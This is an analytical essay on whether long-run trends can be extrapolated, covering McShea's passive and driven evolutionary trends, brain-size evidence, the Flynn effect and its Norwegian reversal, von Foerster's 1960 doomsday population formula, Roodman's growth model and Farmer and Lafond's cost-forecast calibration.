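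### How a maximum can rise without an upward drive

In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea distinguished two ways a trend can arise across many species. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in both directions, but a constraint such as a lower limit lets the group spread in only one. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with body size. If the first species is already close to the smallest workable size, later species can become much larger but hardly any smaller, so the average rises even if being large brings no advantage.

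The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used this idea in his 1996 book *Full House* to attack the belief in evolutionary progress. His model is a random walk with a minimum at zero complexity and no maximum, according to *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, an essay that accuses him of misrepresenting other biologists. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould also says that life's most common level of complexity has never changed, and that all life was single-celled for five-sixths of its history.

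In a simple version of this model, 1,000 independent lineages start at level 0. At each step, each lineage moves up or down by one with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of moving down.

| Steps | Most common level | Average level | Expected highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | about 7.5 | about 34 |
| 10,000 | 0 | about 79 | about 340 |

The highest level increases tenfold between the two rows, even though no lineage tends to rise away from the floor. Someone who recorded only the most advanced lineage in each period, as Russell did with brains, would see apparent progress. The same mistake can happen without a floor. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports Gould's point that lineages spreading freely in both directions also seem to progress if people look only at the leading edge.

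But the simple random walk does not explain the whole record. In the table, the maximum grows with the square root of time, so it takes 100 times as long to rise tenfold. If each step multiplies brain size by a fixed factor, the levels are logarithms of brain size, and the maximum should flatten on a log plot. An exponential or accelerating rise requires something more, such as larger steps, a rapidly growing number of lineages or a bias toward larger brains in some groups.

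### McShea's three tests

McShea's simplest test is to check whether the minimum has risen. If every lineage tends upward, the minimum should rise along with the maximum. Across animals as a whole, the minimum brain size has not risen, since jellyfish have no brain and are still common. This suggests that the trend across all animals is passive, but it is not conclusive, because a few species can stay near the minimum while most others are driven upward.

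Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. Increases and decreases should be about equally common if a trend is passive, but increases should dominate if it is driven. For example, if increases and decreases were equally likely, brain size would rise in 32 or more of 40 independent comparisons only about once in 11,000 tries.

According to *Evolutionary Trends*, comparing a very simple species with its descendants cannot distinguish the two kinds of trend, because the descendants will very probably be more complex in either case. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* cites McShea's advice to use only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are more complex than average. Palaeontologists can rarely identify a true ancestor and its descendant, so they often compare earlier and later members of the same genus.

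The third test uses a subclade, a group of related species within the larger group. A passive trend leaves most species near the floor and a few far above it, so the overall distribution has a long upper tail. But a subclade well above the floor can spread both ways, so its distribution should be roughly symmetrical. If the subclade also has a long upper tail, the trend is probably driven. The cyanobacteria study applied both this test and the ancestor-descendant comparison to bacterial genomes, and concluded that their complexity had been driven upward.

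Whether the trend can be extrapolated depends on where the pressure toward greater intelligence acts. McShea used primate intelligence as an example. If most primate lineages are under pressure to become more intelligent, we can expect the same of ours. If the pressure exists only near the lower limit of intelligence, humans are far enough above it that our lineage is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. Both cases can produce the same rising maximum, but only the first supports a forecast that the trend will continue in humans.

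### Choosing the lineage after seeing the result

Lineweaver argues that the rise of EQ comes largely from the choice of what to plot. Humans have an exceptionally high EQ, and any trait that is extreme today must have developed from something less extreme. He illustrates this with a "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length. If we follow the ancestors of elephants back in time, their noses get steadily shorter, but this doesn't show that evolution favours long noses in general. After removing four lineages from Jerison's plot, including the one leading to humans, Lineweaver found that EQ stayed about the same in the remaining lineages.

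The plot also gives some single species, such as humans, their own line, while another line may represent thousands of species. This gives the exceptions far too much weight.

The apparent trend in horse size depends on which lineage is taken as the endpoint. Horses hardly changed in size for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. Textbooks long presented this history as steady growth. If only a dwarf genus such as *Nannippus* had survived, the same fossils would not have suggested a general trend toward larger horses.

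A further problem with trends in intelligence is that only an intelligent species can plot the history of its own brain, so it will always find a rise in its past, whether that rise was likely or extremely rare. In the blog post *Brain Size Is Not A Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that human-level intelligence is probably not a major obstacle between lifeless matter and a spacefaring civilisation, because the largest brains have kept growing for half a billion years. He overlooks that the maximum brain size on Earth would also have risen if such intelligence appeared on only one planet in a billion.

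### The reply from convergent evolution

Defenders of the trend reply that brains grew in other lineages too. The last common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 310 million years ago and had an EQ below 0.1, whereas birds now reach about 0.8. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and had an EQ of about 0.2. Lori Marino, who led the study of toothed whales, told the National Science Foundation that primates and whales had arrived at "the same cognitive space while evolving along different paths". The usual form of the selection objection does not apply to this study, because her team chose toothed whales rather than human ancestors, but they still chose a group that ended up with large brains.

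Lineweaver answers that these lineages were not really independent. Dolphins and humans inherited the same kinds of nerve cells and many of the same genes for building heads, which limited the evolutionary changes available to both. He makes a similar argument about eyes. The lineages said to have evolved eyes independently had been separate for only about 500 million of their 4,000 million years of evolution, or 12%.

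This is a strong objection to forecasts about other planets, where life would not share those genes, but a weaker one to forecasts about Earth, where animals still have them. If animals with those genes can evolve large brains repeatedly, they may do so again.

Even if evolution converged on a high EQ, that would not show that it converges on technology. Dolphins have had large brains for at least 15 million years without building anything, perhaps because they live underwater and have no hands. Lineweaver concludes that a high EQ may be necessary for building radio telescopes but is not sufficient.

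The absence of a second technological species on Earth is also hard to interpret. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether human intelligence is as unique as people assume, since crows and other animals also use tools. It also considers whether two species with human-like intelligence could coexist on Earth. If the first such species suppresses the others, we would find only one, even though several were likely to arise.

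*Children of time* explains the trend differently. It finds that the evolutionary preconditions for human-like intelligence all appeared within about the last 102 million years, and argues that life was diversifying exponentially. More lineages meant more kinds of behaviour and therefore more chances for high intelligence to evolve. On this view, the chance of an intelligent species appearing can rise over time even without a general pressure on animals to become more intelligent.

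### Newer analyses of mammals and human ancestors

The study that Hanson discussed compared 511 living and fossil mammal species and found that trends in relative brain size varied widely between groups. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Mammalian Brain and Body Size*, analysed about 1,500 species and found that the relationship between brain and body size is curved even on a log scale, so no single exponent in the EQ formula is right for all mammals. A straight line overestimates the expected brain size of the largest animals, which makes them look less encephalized than they are.

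After correcting for the curve, Venditti and colleagues found a trend toward larger relative brain size only in primates, rodents and carnivores, and it was by far the strongest in primates. A reader of Hanson's post had noted that the 511-species study found no such trend in carnivores, so the result for at least one order depends on data and method.

Average brain size among human ancestors could have risen because brains grew within each species or because large-brained species replaced small-brained ones. In *Hominin Brain Size Increase Has Emerged from Within-Species Encephalization*, Püschel and colleagues (2024) used fossils spanning about seven million years to separate the two explanations. They found that relative brain size grew within species, and did so faster in more recent ones. The remaining differences between species were related to body mass, not to time.

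These results count against a purely passive explanation of brain growth in our own lineage, because brains kept growing in species already well above the minimum size. They also count against Drake's idea of a general trend. The evidence supports a driven trend toward larger brains in a few groups, with an unusually strong one among human ancestors.

### A century of rising IQ scores

IQ records avoid one weakness of the fossil record, because psychologists can test large parts of a population and do not have to choose a successful lineage in hindsight. Test publishers periodically set the average score of a new reference group to 100 and the standard deviation to 15, which hides any change in performance. Researchers can see the change only when people from different generations take the same test, or when one group takes both an old and a new version.

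The political scientist James Flynn found in *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984) that Americans' average IQ scores rose almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers now call such gains the Flynn effect. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Pietschnig and Voracek combined data from 1909 to 2013 on almost four million participants, in 271 samples from 31 countries.

| Type of score | Average gain per decade |
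|---|---|
| Fluid: solving unfamiliar problems | 4.1 points |
| Spatial: reasoning about shapes | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale: the overall score | 2.8 points |
| Crystallised: learned knowledge such as vocabulary | 2.1 points |

The gains were larger for adults than for children and became smaller in recent decades, so the average gain is a poor guide to future scores. It is equally unreliable for the past, because extending the full-scale gain back a century gives people at that time an average IQ of 72 by modern standards. That is close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and few researchers believe it describes their actual mental ability.

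Flynn saw a similar problem in the Netherlands, where young men gained about 20 points on a test of abstract patterns between 1952 and 1982. If scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of that size makes scores above 150 about 50 times as common. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), Flynn reasoned that such an increase in real intelligence should have caused an obvious cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of one. Scores had risen, but the assumption linking high scores to exceptional achievement had failed.

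### The reversal among Norwegian conscripts

Norway has tested nearly every young man called up for military service since the 1950s. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) covers more than 700,000 men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to around 1975 and then fell for those born later. If scores had kept rising at the worldwide average rate, men born in 1991 would have scored about 4.5 points higher than those born in 1975.

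One proposed explanation was a change in who was having children. If parents with lower scores had larger families, the national average could fall even if every family's children did as well as before. Immigration could also shift the average by changing the mix of families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested such explanations by comparing brothers born in different years.

Among brothers born in 1975 and 1985, the younger scored lower on average, even after allowing for the small disadvantage of later-born sons. The gap was large enough to account for the national decline. If the average had fallen only because more sons came from low-scoring families, the brothers' scores would have been about the same after that allowance. Comparisons of brothers born earlier also reproduced the rise in scores and the turning point.

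Changes in the mix of families, whether through genes or immigration, are therefore an implausible main cause of either the rise or the fall. The cause must be something that changed between brothers, such as schooling, leisure, health or attitudes to the test. The design cannot separate these causes. It also covers only men, and only families with at least two sons contribute to the comparison.

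News reports described the decline as a loss of seven IQ points per generation. But the data cover only 16 birth years after the peak, so this figure extends the decline well beyond the observed period. Extrapolating this way repeats the mistake of assuming that the earlier gains would continue.

### When the same score means a different ability

A comparison between generations also depends on measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability should get the same score on average regardless of when they were born. In a simple model with a single ability, the average score of a generation on one part of a test is

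score = τ + λ × ability

where τ is the expected score at an ability of zero and λ is how strongly the score depends on ability. Invariance requires τ and λ to be the same for both generations. If they are, the gain on each part must equal λ times the gain in ability.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8 for one part of a test and 0.4 for another. A 5-point rise in ability should raise the scores by 4 and 2 points. If the scores rise by 1 and 8 points, ability would have to rise by 1.25 points to explain the first and by 20 points to explain the second. No single increase in ability can explain both, so something else must have changed at least one of the scores.

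*Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) applied this kind of check to five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and invariance failed in all five. The gains therefore could not come entirely from the abilities the tests were designed to measure, although part of them still might. AI benchmarks have the same problem when scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

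Gains in IQ scores can differ widely between types of question. Flynn (2007), in *What Is Intelligence?*, reports that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on questions asking what two things have in common, but only about 2 points on arithmetic and general knowledge. When asked how dogs and rabbits are alike, a child a century ago might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The expected answer is that both are mammals. Modern children may score higher partly because school has taught them to sort things into scientific categories, which is a useful skill but much narrower than general intelligence.

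Measurement invariance matters for the reversal too, since a fall in scores need not mean an equal fall in ability. *A Negative Flynn Effect in Finland* (Dutton and Lynn, 2013) reports that Finnish conscripts also scored lower after 1997. *Looking for Flynn Effects in a Recent Online U.S. Adult Sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) examined about 394,000 Americans tested between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, abstract patterns, and series of letters and numbers, but rose between 2011 and 2018 for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects.

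The American results extend the evidence of a decline to 2018, but they come from volunteers who took an online test, and the mix of volunteers or their motivation may have changed. The Norwegian men born in 1991 reached conscription age around 2010, so their scores cannot show whether the decline there has continued since then. The studies show that the rise has stopped or reversed in several rich countries on many tests, but they do not establish a worldwide decline or a rate that a forecaster could safely extend.

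## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The three University of Illinois researchers explained this growth by people's ability to communicate and solve problems together, which makes the forecast relevant here even though population does not measure intelligence.

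Their model contains a feedback loop, in which more people find better ways to support life, which allows the population to grow further. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes many later models of accelerating progress that share this loop. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out, also in 1960, that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Kurzweil's accelerating returns involve a similar loop with technology in place of people, and some forecasts of AI assume that AI systems will speed up the research that improves them.

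### Growth that feeds on itself

In most species crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply along a logistic curve that levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues describe such animals as players in a game against each other. People can talk, so they can form coalitions, which can grow until all of humanity is playing a two-person game against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, growth per person rises with population instead of falling.

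Let N be the population and *a* its growth rate per person, which is births minus deaths per head per year. The model assumes that

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The population gains aN people a year, so

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Collecting the N terms on one side and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

where t₀ comes from the constant of integration. Solving for N gives

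N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

with K = (k/a₀)^k. As the date t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The paper calls t₀ "doomsday".

This is hyperbolic growth. In the simplest case, k = 1, the growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on the time remaining. With 64 years left, the population is growing by about 1.6% a year, and it doubles in 32 years because the rate keeps rising. It doubles again in 16 years and again in 8, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. A population growing exponentially at the initial rate would be only 2.7 times as large after 64 years.

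The infinity depends on the exact form of the loop. In 1988 the economist Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology stimulate each other, but growth is double exponential, like Kurzweil's, and so stays finite. Michael Kremer's 1993 adaptation of Lee's model made an infinity possible again.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to almost their own day, leaving out those that seemed to copy others. They fitted the formula by least squares, which minimises the squared errors:

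| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| t₀, the date of infinite population | 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7% (root-mean-square deviation). Since k is so close to 1, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population.

### What Charlemagne could have predicted

Von Foerster and colleagues also checked the date by estimating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues thought they could predict it to within about 10 years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point.

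This compares earlier forecasts of t₀ with the 1960 forecast, all from the same formula. It resembles a hindcast but does not compare the forecasts with what happened. Their agreement suggests that growth had followed one curve for a long time, but provides no information about whether growth would continue to follow it.

The errors shrank mainly because the date was getting closer. The error of 300 years at Charlemagne's coronation in 800 is about a quarter of the time then remaining until 2026, and so is the error at Elizabeth's death in 1603. The share is about a seventh for Napoleon in 1804 and for the 1960 forecast. More than eleven centuries of extra data cut the error, relative to the forecast distance, by less than half.

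The 4% figure is also misleading because it counts years since the birth of Christ rather than growth. On the fitted curve, the population doubled about five times between then and 1958. It would have to double another six times to reach the level forecast for one year before doomsday, so the extrapolation covered more growth than the whole record.

Better data weaken the check further. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the curve to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was much slower before 1700 than after it. The paper fits the earlier period with a related curve that starts out exponential, becomes hyperbolic, and reaches infinity in 3130. A forecaster in 1700 with these data would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries, whereas the 1960 paper gives an error of 110 years for a forecast by Elizabeth a century earlier.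 The same curve gives about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number.

The range of ±5.50 years measures how closely the data fix t₀ if the formula is right. It leaves out the chance that growth will depart from the formula. Von Foerster and colleagues knew that the formula had limits when run backwards, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past, but did not ask whether another of their assumptions might fail in the near future.

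### The date of the divergence

The year 2000 is 26.87 years before 2026.87. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.990 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a forecast of 6.9 billion people for 2000. The table lists forecasts for other years, calculated the same way, alongside the real population and the growth rate that the formula required.

| Year | Forecast (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Required growth per year |
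|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |

For three decades the real population was slightly above the curve. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population diverged from it around 1993. In October 2026, five weeks before the forecast date, the world has a little over eight billion people.

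The growth rate peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his 2020 paper. The formula required 2.1% growth by about 1980 and faster growth every year after that. Actual growth was slower than this by then, but the population stayed close to the curve for more than another decade because it had started slightly above it and grown faster than required in the 1960s. Anyone who compared only the population totals would have thought the forecast was succeeding long after growth had begun to slow.

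Critics objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so if each had a child every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The growth rate predicted by the formula passes that limit around the end of 2022.

### Why more resources stopped producing more people

Population stopped following the curve because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. In between, births far exceed deaths and the population grows quickly. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

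One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology increased the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If this is right, the progress that had sped up population growth for centuries later slowed it down. People could still produce ideas, and ideas could still raise output, but the loop broke because extra output no longer led to more people.

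This was a structural break, and the world totals showed no sign of it beforehand. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals to reduce the influence of local fluctuations and migration, which was sensible for fitting a smooth curve but obscured the countries where the demographic transition was already far advanced. In France, families had been getting smaller since around 1800. A forecaster who looked at separate countries in 1960 could have seen that richer societies tend to have lower birth rates, though not when the rest of the world would follow.

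### A joke and a warning

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate was uncertain by more than five years either way, so it could not justify choosing one day over another. When the paper appeared, Time's news report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained that he wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble, and that he did not believe in a literal infinity.

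Pessimists expected population to outgrow the food supply, while optimists trusted technology to keep up. In the paper, von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists, reasoning that technology had kept up for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more. They concluded that people's descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. For this, people would have to halve the birth rate, so that the average family had just over two children. Suggestions at the time included heavy taxes on larger families. (Time noted that von Foerster had three children.)

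The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The population has still grown, partly because death rates have also fallen. But the lower birth rate means the world has roughly followed the paper's advice, and defenders can say that a warning succeeds when people act in time to prevent the outcome.

This defence is only partly convincing. The forecast was conditional, since the paper's subtitle includes the words "if it grows as it has grown", and a conditional forecast does not fail when its condition no longer holds. However, von Foerster and colleagues thought that lowering birth rates would require deliberate control, which would be extraordinarily difficult to establish and harder the longer people waited. Some governments did impose limits, most notably China's, but in most countries couples chose smaller families without such limits.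 The model could not represent that choice because growth in it depended only on the number of people.

### A peak in place of an infinity

Yakovenko accepts that population followed a hyperbola, but only from about 1700 to 2000, and his curve reaches infinity in 2030. He thinks fossil fuels made this growth possible, whereas the 1960 paper credited communication. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population over those three centuries, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. But more people would burn more fuel whatever caused the population to grow, so this does not show which explanation is right. The difference matters for forecasting because growth based on fossil fuels could end when people stop burning them, even if communication keeps improving.

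To remove the infinity, he changes the formula to

N = 263 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

with N in billions. Long before 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the curve is almost a hyperbola. In 2030 it limits the population to a peak of 8.23 billion. The formula depends only on the distance from 2030, so population falls afterwards exactly as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The fit is good from 1700 to 2023, but the population was rising in all those years, so the predicted fall comes from the symmetry of the chosen curve. Yakovenko also considered a formula by the physicist Sergei Kapitza in which population levels off at a maximum. He rejected it because it puts the largest yearly increase at the date of the infinity, but the increase had already peaked around 2000. This is a reasonable argument against Kapitza's curve, but it does not rule out every curve with a slower fall or a later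 peak. In its 2024 report, the United Nations, whose forecasts start from births and deaths, expected a peak in the mid-2080s.

The predicted maximum of 8.23 billion is also very close to recent figures. Population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, and at 0.9% annual growth it would pass the maximum before the end of 2025. Yakovenko says a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. That may be true of his account of ten thousand years, but a forecast date of 2030 has little practical value if it could be off by that much.

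His paper also shows that even a long record can leave such a date uncertain. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had fitted population data up to 2000 with curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050. They needed only small changes in k, from 0.88 to 1.14, to make each date fit.

### Roodman's model of economic output

Roodman applied the loop to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought output was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. For most of history, therefore, the series largely tracks population.

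In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the feedback from the size of the economy, and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, estimated from the data to be slightly below zero. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the feedback term about 46% larger.

The shocks occur at every moment, and their effects persist. A plague that shrinks the economy also weakens the feedback, which delays all later growth. Repeated runs of the model from the same starting point therefore produce different histories. Among 20 published simulations, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. The model gives a probability for each date instead of a single date like the 1960 formula.

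Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. But when he started the simulations from 2019, the probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. Including different observations gave medians between 2041 and 2060. For population, the same kind of model gave 2175.

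These probabilities assume that the model is correct, and Roodman's own tests give reasons to doubt it. For each observation, he fitted the model to the earlier data and checked where the actual value fell among the simulated ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Since 1990 all the values have been low. The model therefore underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated recent growth. If it were correct, high and low values would be mixed at random.

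The predicted date has also moved. With data through 2000, the median was 2031. Adding another 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047, so the predicted date moved away almost as fast as time passed.

Even so, Roodman does not dismiss the result, because standard economic theory can produce the same acceleration. Robert Solow's 1950s growth model settles into steady growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, unaffected by the economy. In reality, richer societies spend more on research. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output, the economy can add four units to each input over the next generation instead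 of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36.

In models of this kind, the economy typically grows to infinity or decays towards zero, and it grows steadily only under special assumptions. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He therefore treats the 2047 projection as a sign that the growth process is unstable, so that output could rise steeply, crash or do both. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a rise. Output cannot actually become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy.

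The main evidence against instability is that American output per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Roodman replies that economists have no equally natural explanation for this steadiness. Charles Jones proposed population growth as the underlying source, but American population growth has fallen to a quarter of its rate in the 1820s without a matching slowdown in the growth of output per person.

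The claim that growth is unstable is easier to defend than a forecast of a specific date, but much harder to test. Either a boom or a collapse would support it. A long period of steady growth should count against it, but Roodman allows that the steadiness so far may be only a pause lasting a century or so.

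## Testing cost trends on 53 technologies

Roodman's claim is hard to test because there is only one world economy. There are many technologies, however, and many have yearly cost records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond of the University of Oxford used such records to make thousands of forecasts of past costs, then used the errors to work out how far to trust a new forecast. This is the most developed method for judging the reliability of a trend forecast. They forecast the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Unit cost doesn't measure intelligence, but forecasting either one raises the question of whether the past rate will continue.

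Most of the data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve DataBase, whose compilers used whatever cost records they could find in published work. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer hardware and beer. Each record covers 8 to 79 years. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar modules, 39% for transistors and 57% for sequencing a human genome.

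They then dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose costs showed no statistically significant decline at the 10% level over their full records. This left 53.

The hindcasts, each based on six years of data (five yearly changes), produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Technologies with long records supply far more forecasts than those with short ones, and milk alone accounts for about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond got much the same results when they gave every technology equal weight.

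### A fixed line or a random walk

Forecasters usually fit a trend by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This assumes that the line is fixed and that deviations from it don't carry over from one year to the next. For example, if a shortage raises this year's cost 20% above the line, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of the cost, the model is

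y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, so shocks accumulate. After a 20% rise, the model expects costs to resume falling at the usual rate from the higher level, and to stay 20% above the old path permanently unless another shock happens to cancel the first.

The two models can give very different forecasts from the same data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted a fixed line to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years of the data, so the forecast began with a sudden drop back to the line. Solar prices fell steeply soon afterwards, so the fixed line did well in this case. But across many technologies, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average,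 especially for the near future.

The random walk also gives more realistic intervals. A forecast from a fixed line whose slope is known is as certain for 20 years ahead as for next year. With a random walk, the typical error from shocks alone is √20 (about 4.5) times as large after 20 years as after one.

The fixed line also makes the slope look too certain. It treats noise as temporary, so every observation helps to estimate the slope. In a random walk, shocks last, and the estimated slope is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. Even in a 30-year record, the observations in between don't affect that estimate.

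### How fast the errors grow

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and forecasts *d* years ahead. The error in the logarithm of the cost is

error = d × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of d future shocks

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. If they are independent, their variances add, so the second part has a variance of dK². The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by *d*, and its variance by d². The total is

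variance of the error = K²(d + d²/m)

The forecaster doesn't know K either and has to estimate it from the same few changes. Sometimes the estimate will be too low, which makes the error look very large by comparison. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3):

normalized squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (d + d²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead from five past changes, this gives (4/2) × (5 + 25/5) = 20. The square root is about 4.5, so the typical error is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With 20 past changes, it is about 2.6 times.

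| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 past changes | Typical error, 20 past changes | Typical error, drift and K known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The last column shows the error that no amount of past data can remove. In short-range forecasts, most of the error comes from future shocks. Error from misestimating the slope matters equally when the forecast covers as many years as the past data, and matters more in longer forecasts.

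The size of an error of 4.5 standard deviations depends on the technology. If yearly shocks are typically 10%, the forecast cost will be off by a factor of about 1.6. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that K, the typical size of the shocks, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both measured in logarithms. For a fast-improving technology, a typical five-year forecast would be wrong by about 3.6 years' worth of normal progress if it were based on five past changes, and by about two years' worth if it were based on 20. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations.

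### Shocks that continue into the next year

The real errors turned out to be larger than this formula predicts, with mean squares about twice as high. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks in successive years are positively correlated. A shortage that raises the cost this year, for instance, may raise it further next year. They changed the model to

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

where v(t) is a new shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that arrives this year. A shock therefore changes the cost by 1 + θ times its initial size in the long run. With θ at 0.63, the value they chose, the variance of a long-range error is about 1.9 times what the yearly fluctuations alone suggest, so intervals need to be almost 40% wider.

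Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the model's errors match those in the hindcasts. When they estimated θ from the yearly changes of each technology, the average was only about 0.25. This difference suggests that lingering shocks may not fully explain the errors. For example, if the underlying rate of improvement sometimes changes, which the model doesn't account for, long-range errors will grow and a higher θ will partly compensate. Farmer and Lafond think a single value for all technologies is probably wrong, but most of the records are too short for separate estimates.

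### Checking the intervals on many technologies at once

A single record cannot show whether a method's prediction intervals are calibrated. Tsai and colleagues describe a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014 and found that every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the prediction intervals. This is encouraging, but intervals that were much too wide would also have contained every count.

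Farmer and Lafond pooled the technologies to get enough forecasts to check calibration. A 10% error would be large for milk and small for DNA sequencing, so they divided each error by the technology's recent volatility and by the factor by which errors are expected to grow with forecast distance. If all technologies follow the same kind of random walk and differ only in drift and volatility, the rescaled errors should all follow a single known Student distribution.

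The hindcast errors followed the predicted distribution closely. Because the hindcasts overlap, the usual statistical tests would overstate the evidence, so the authors simulated 10,000 artificial datasets with the same structure. With θ at 0.63, the model passed, since between 16% and 21% of the simulations deviated from the predicted distribution by more than the real data did, depending on the measure of deviation. With θ at 0.25, only about 1% or less did, and with independent shocks the fit was even worse.

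This is good evidence of calibration for the group as a whole, though not fully independent, because θ had already been tuned to the same errors. Still, tuning one number could not have guaranteed a match at almost every distance from 1 to 20 years. At one and two years, the real errors were somewhat larger than predicted. The result also doesn't show that the intervals are right for each technology, since errors larger than predicted for some and smaller for others could cancel out when pooled.

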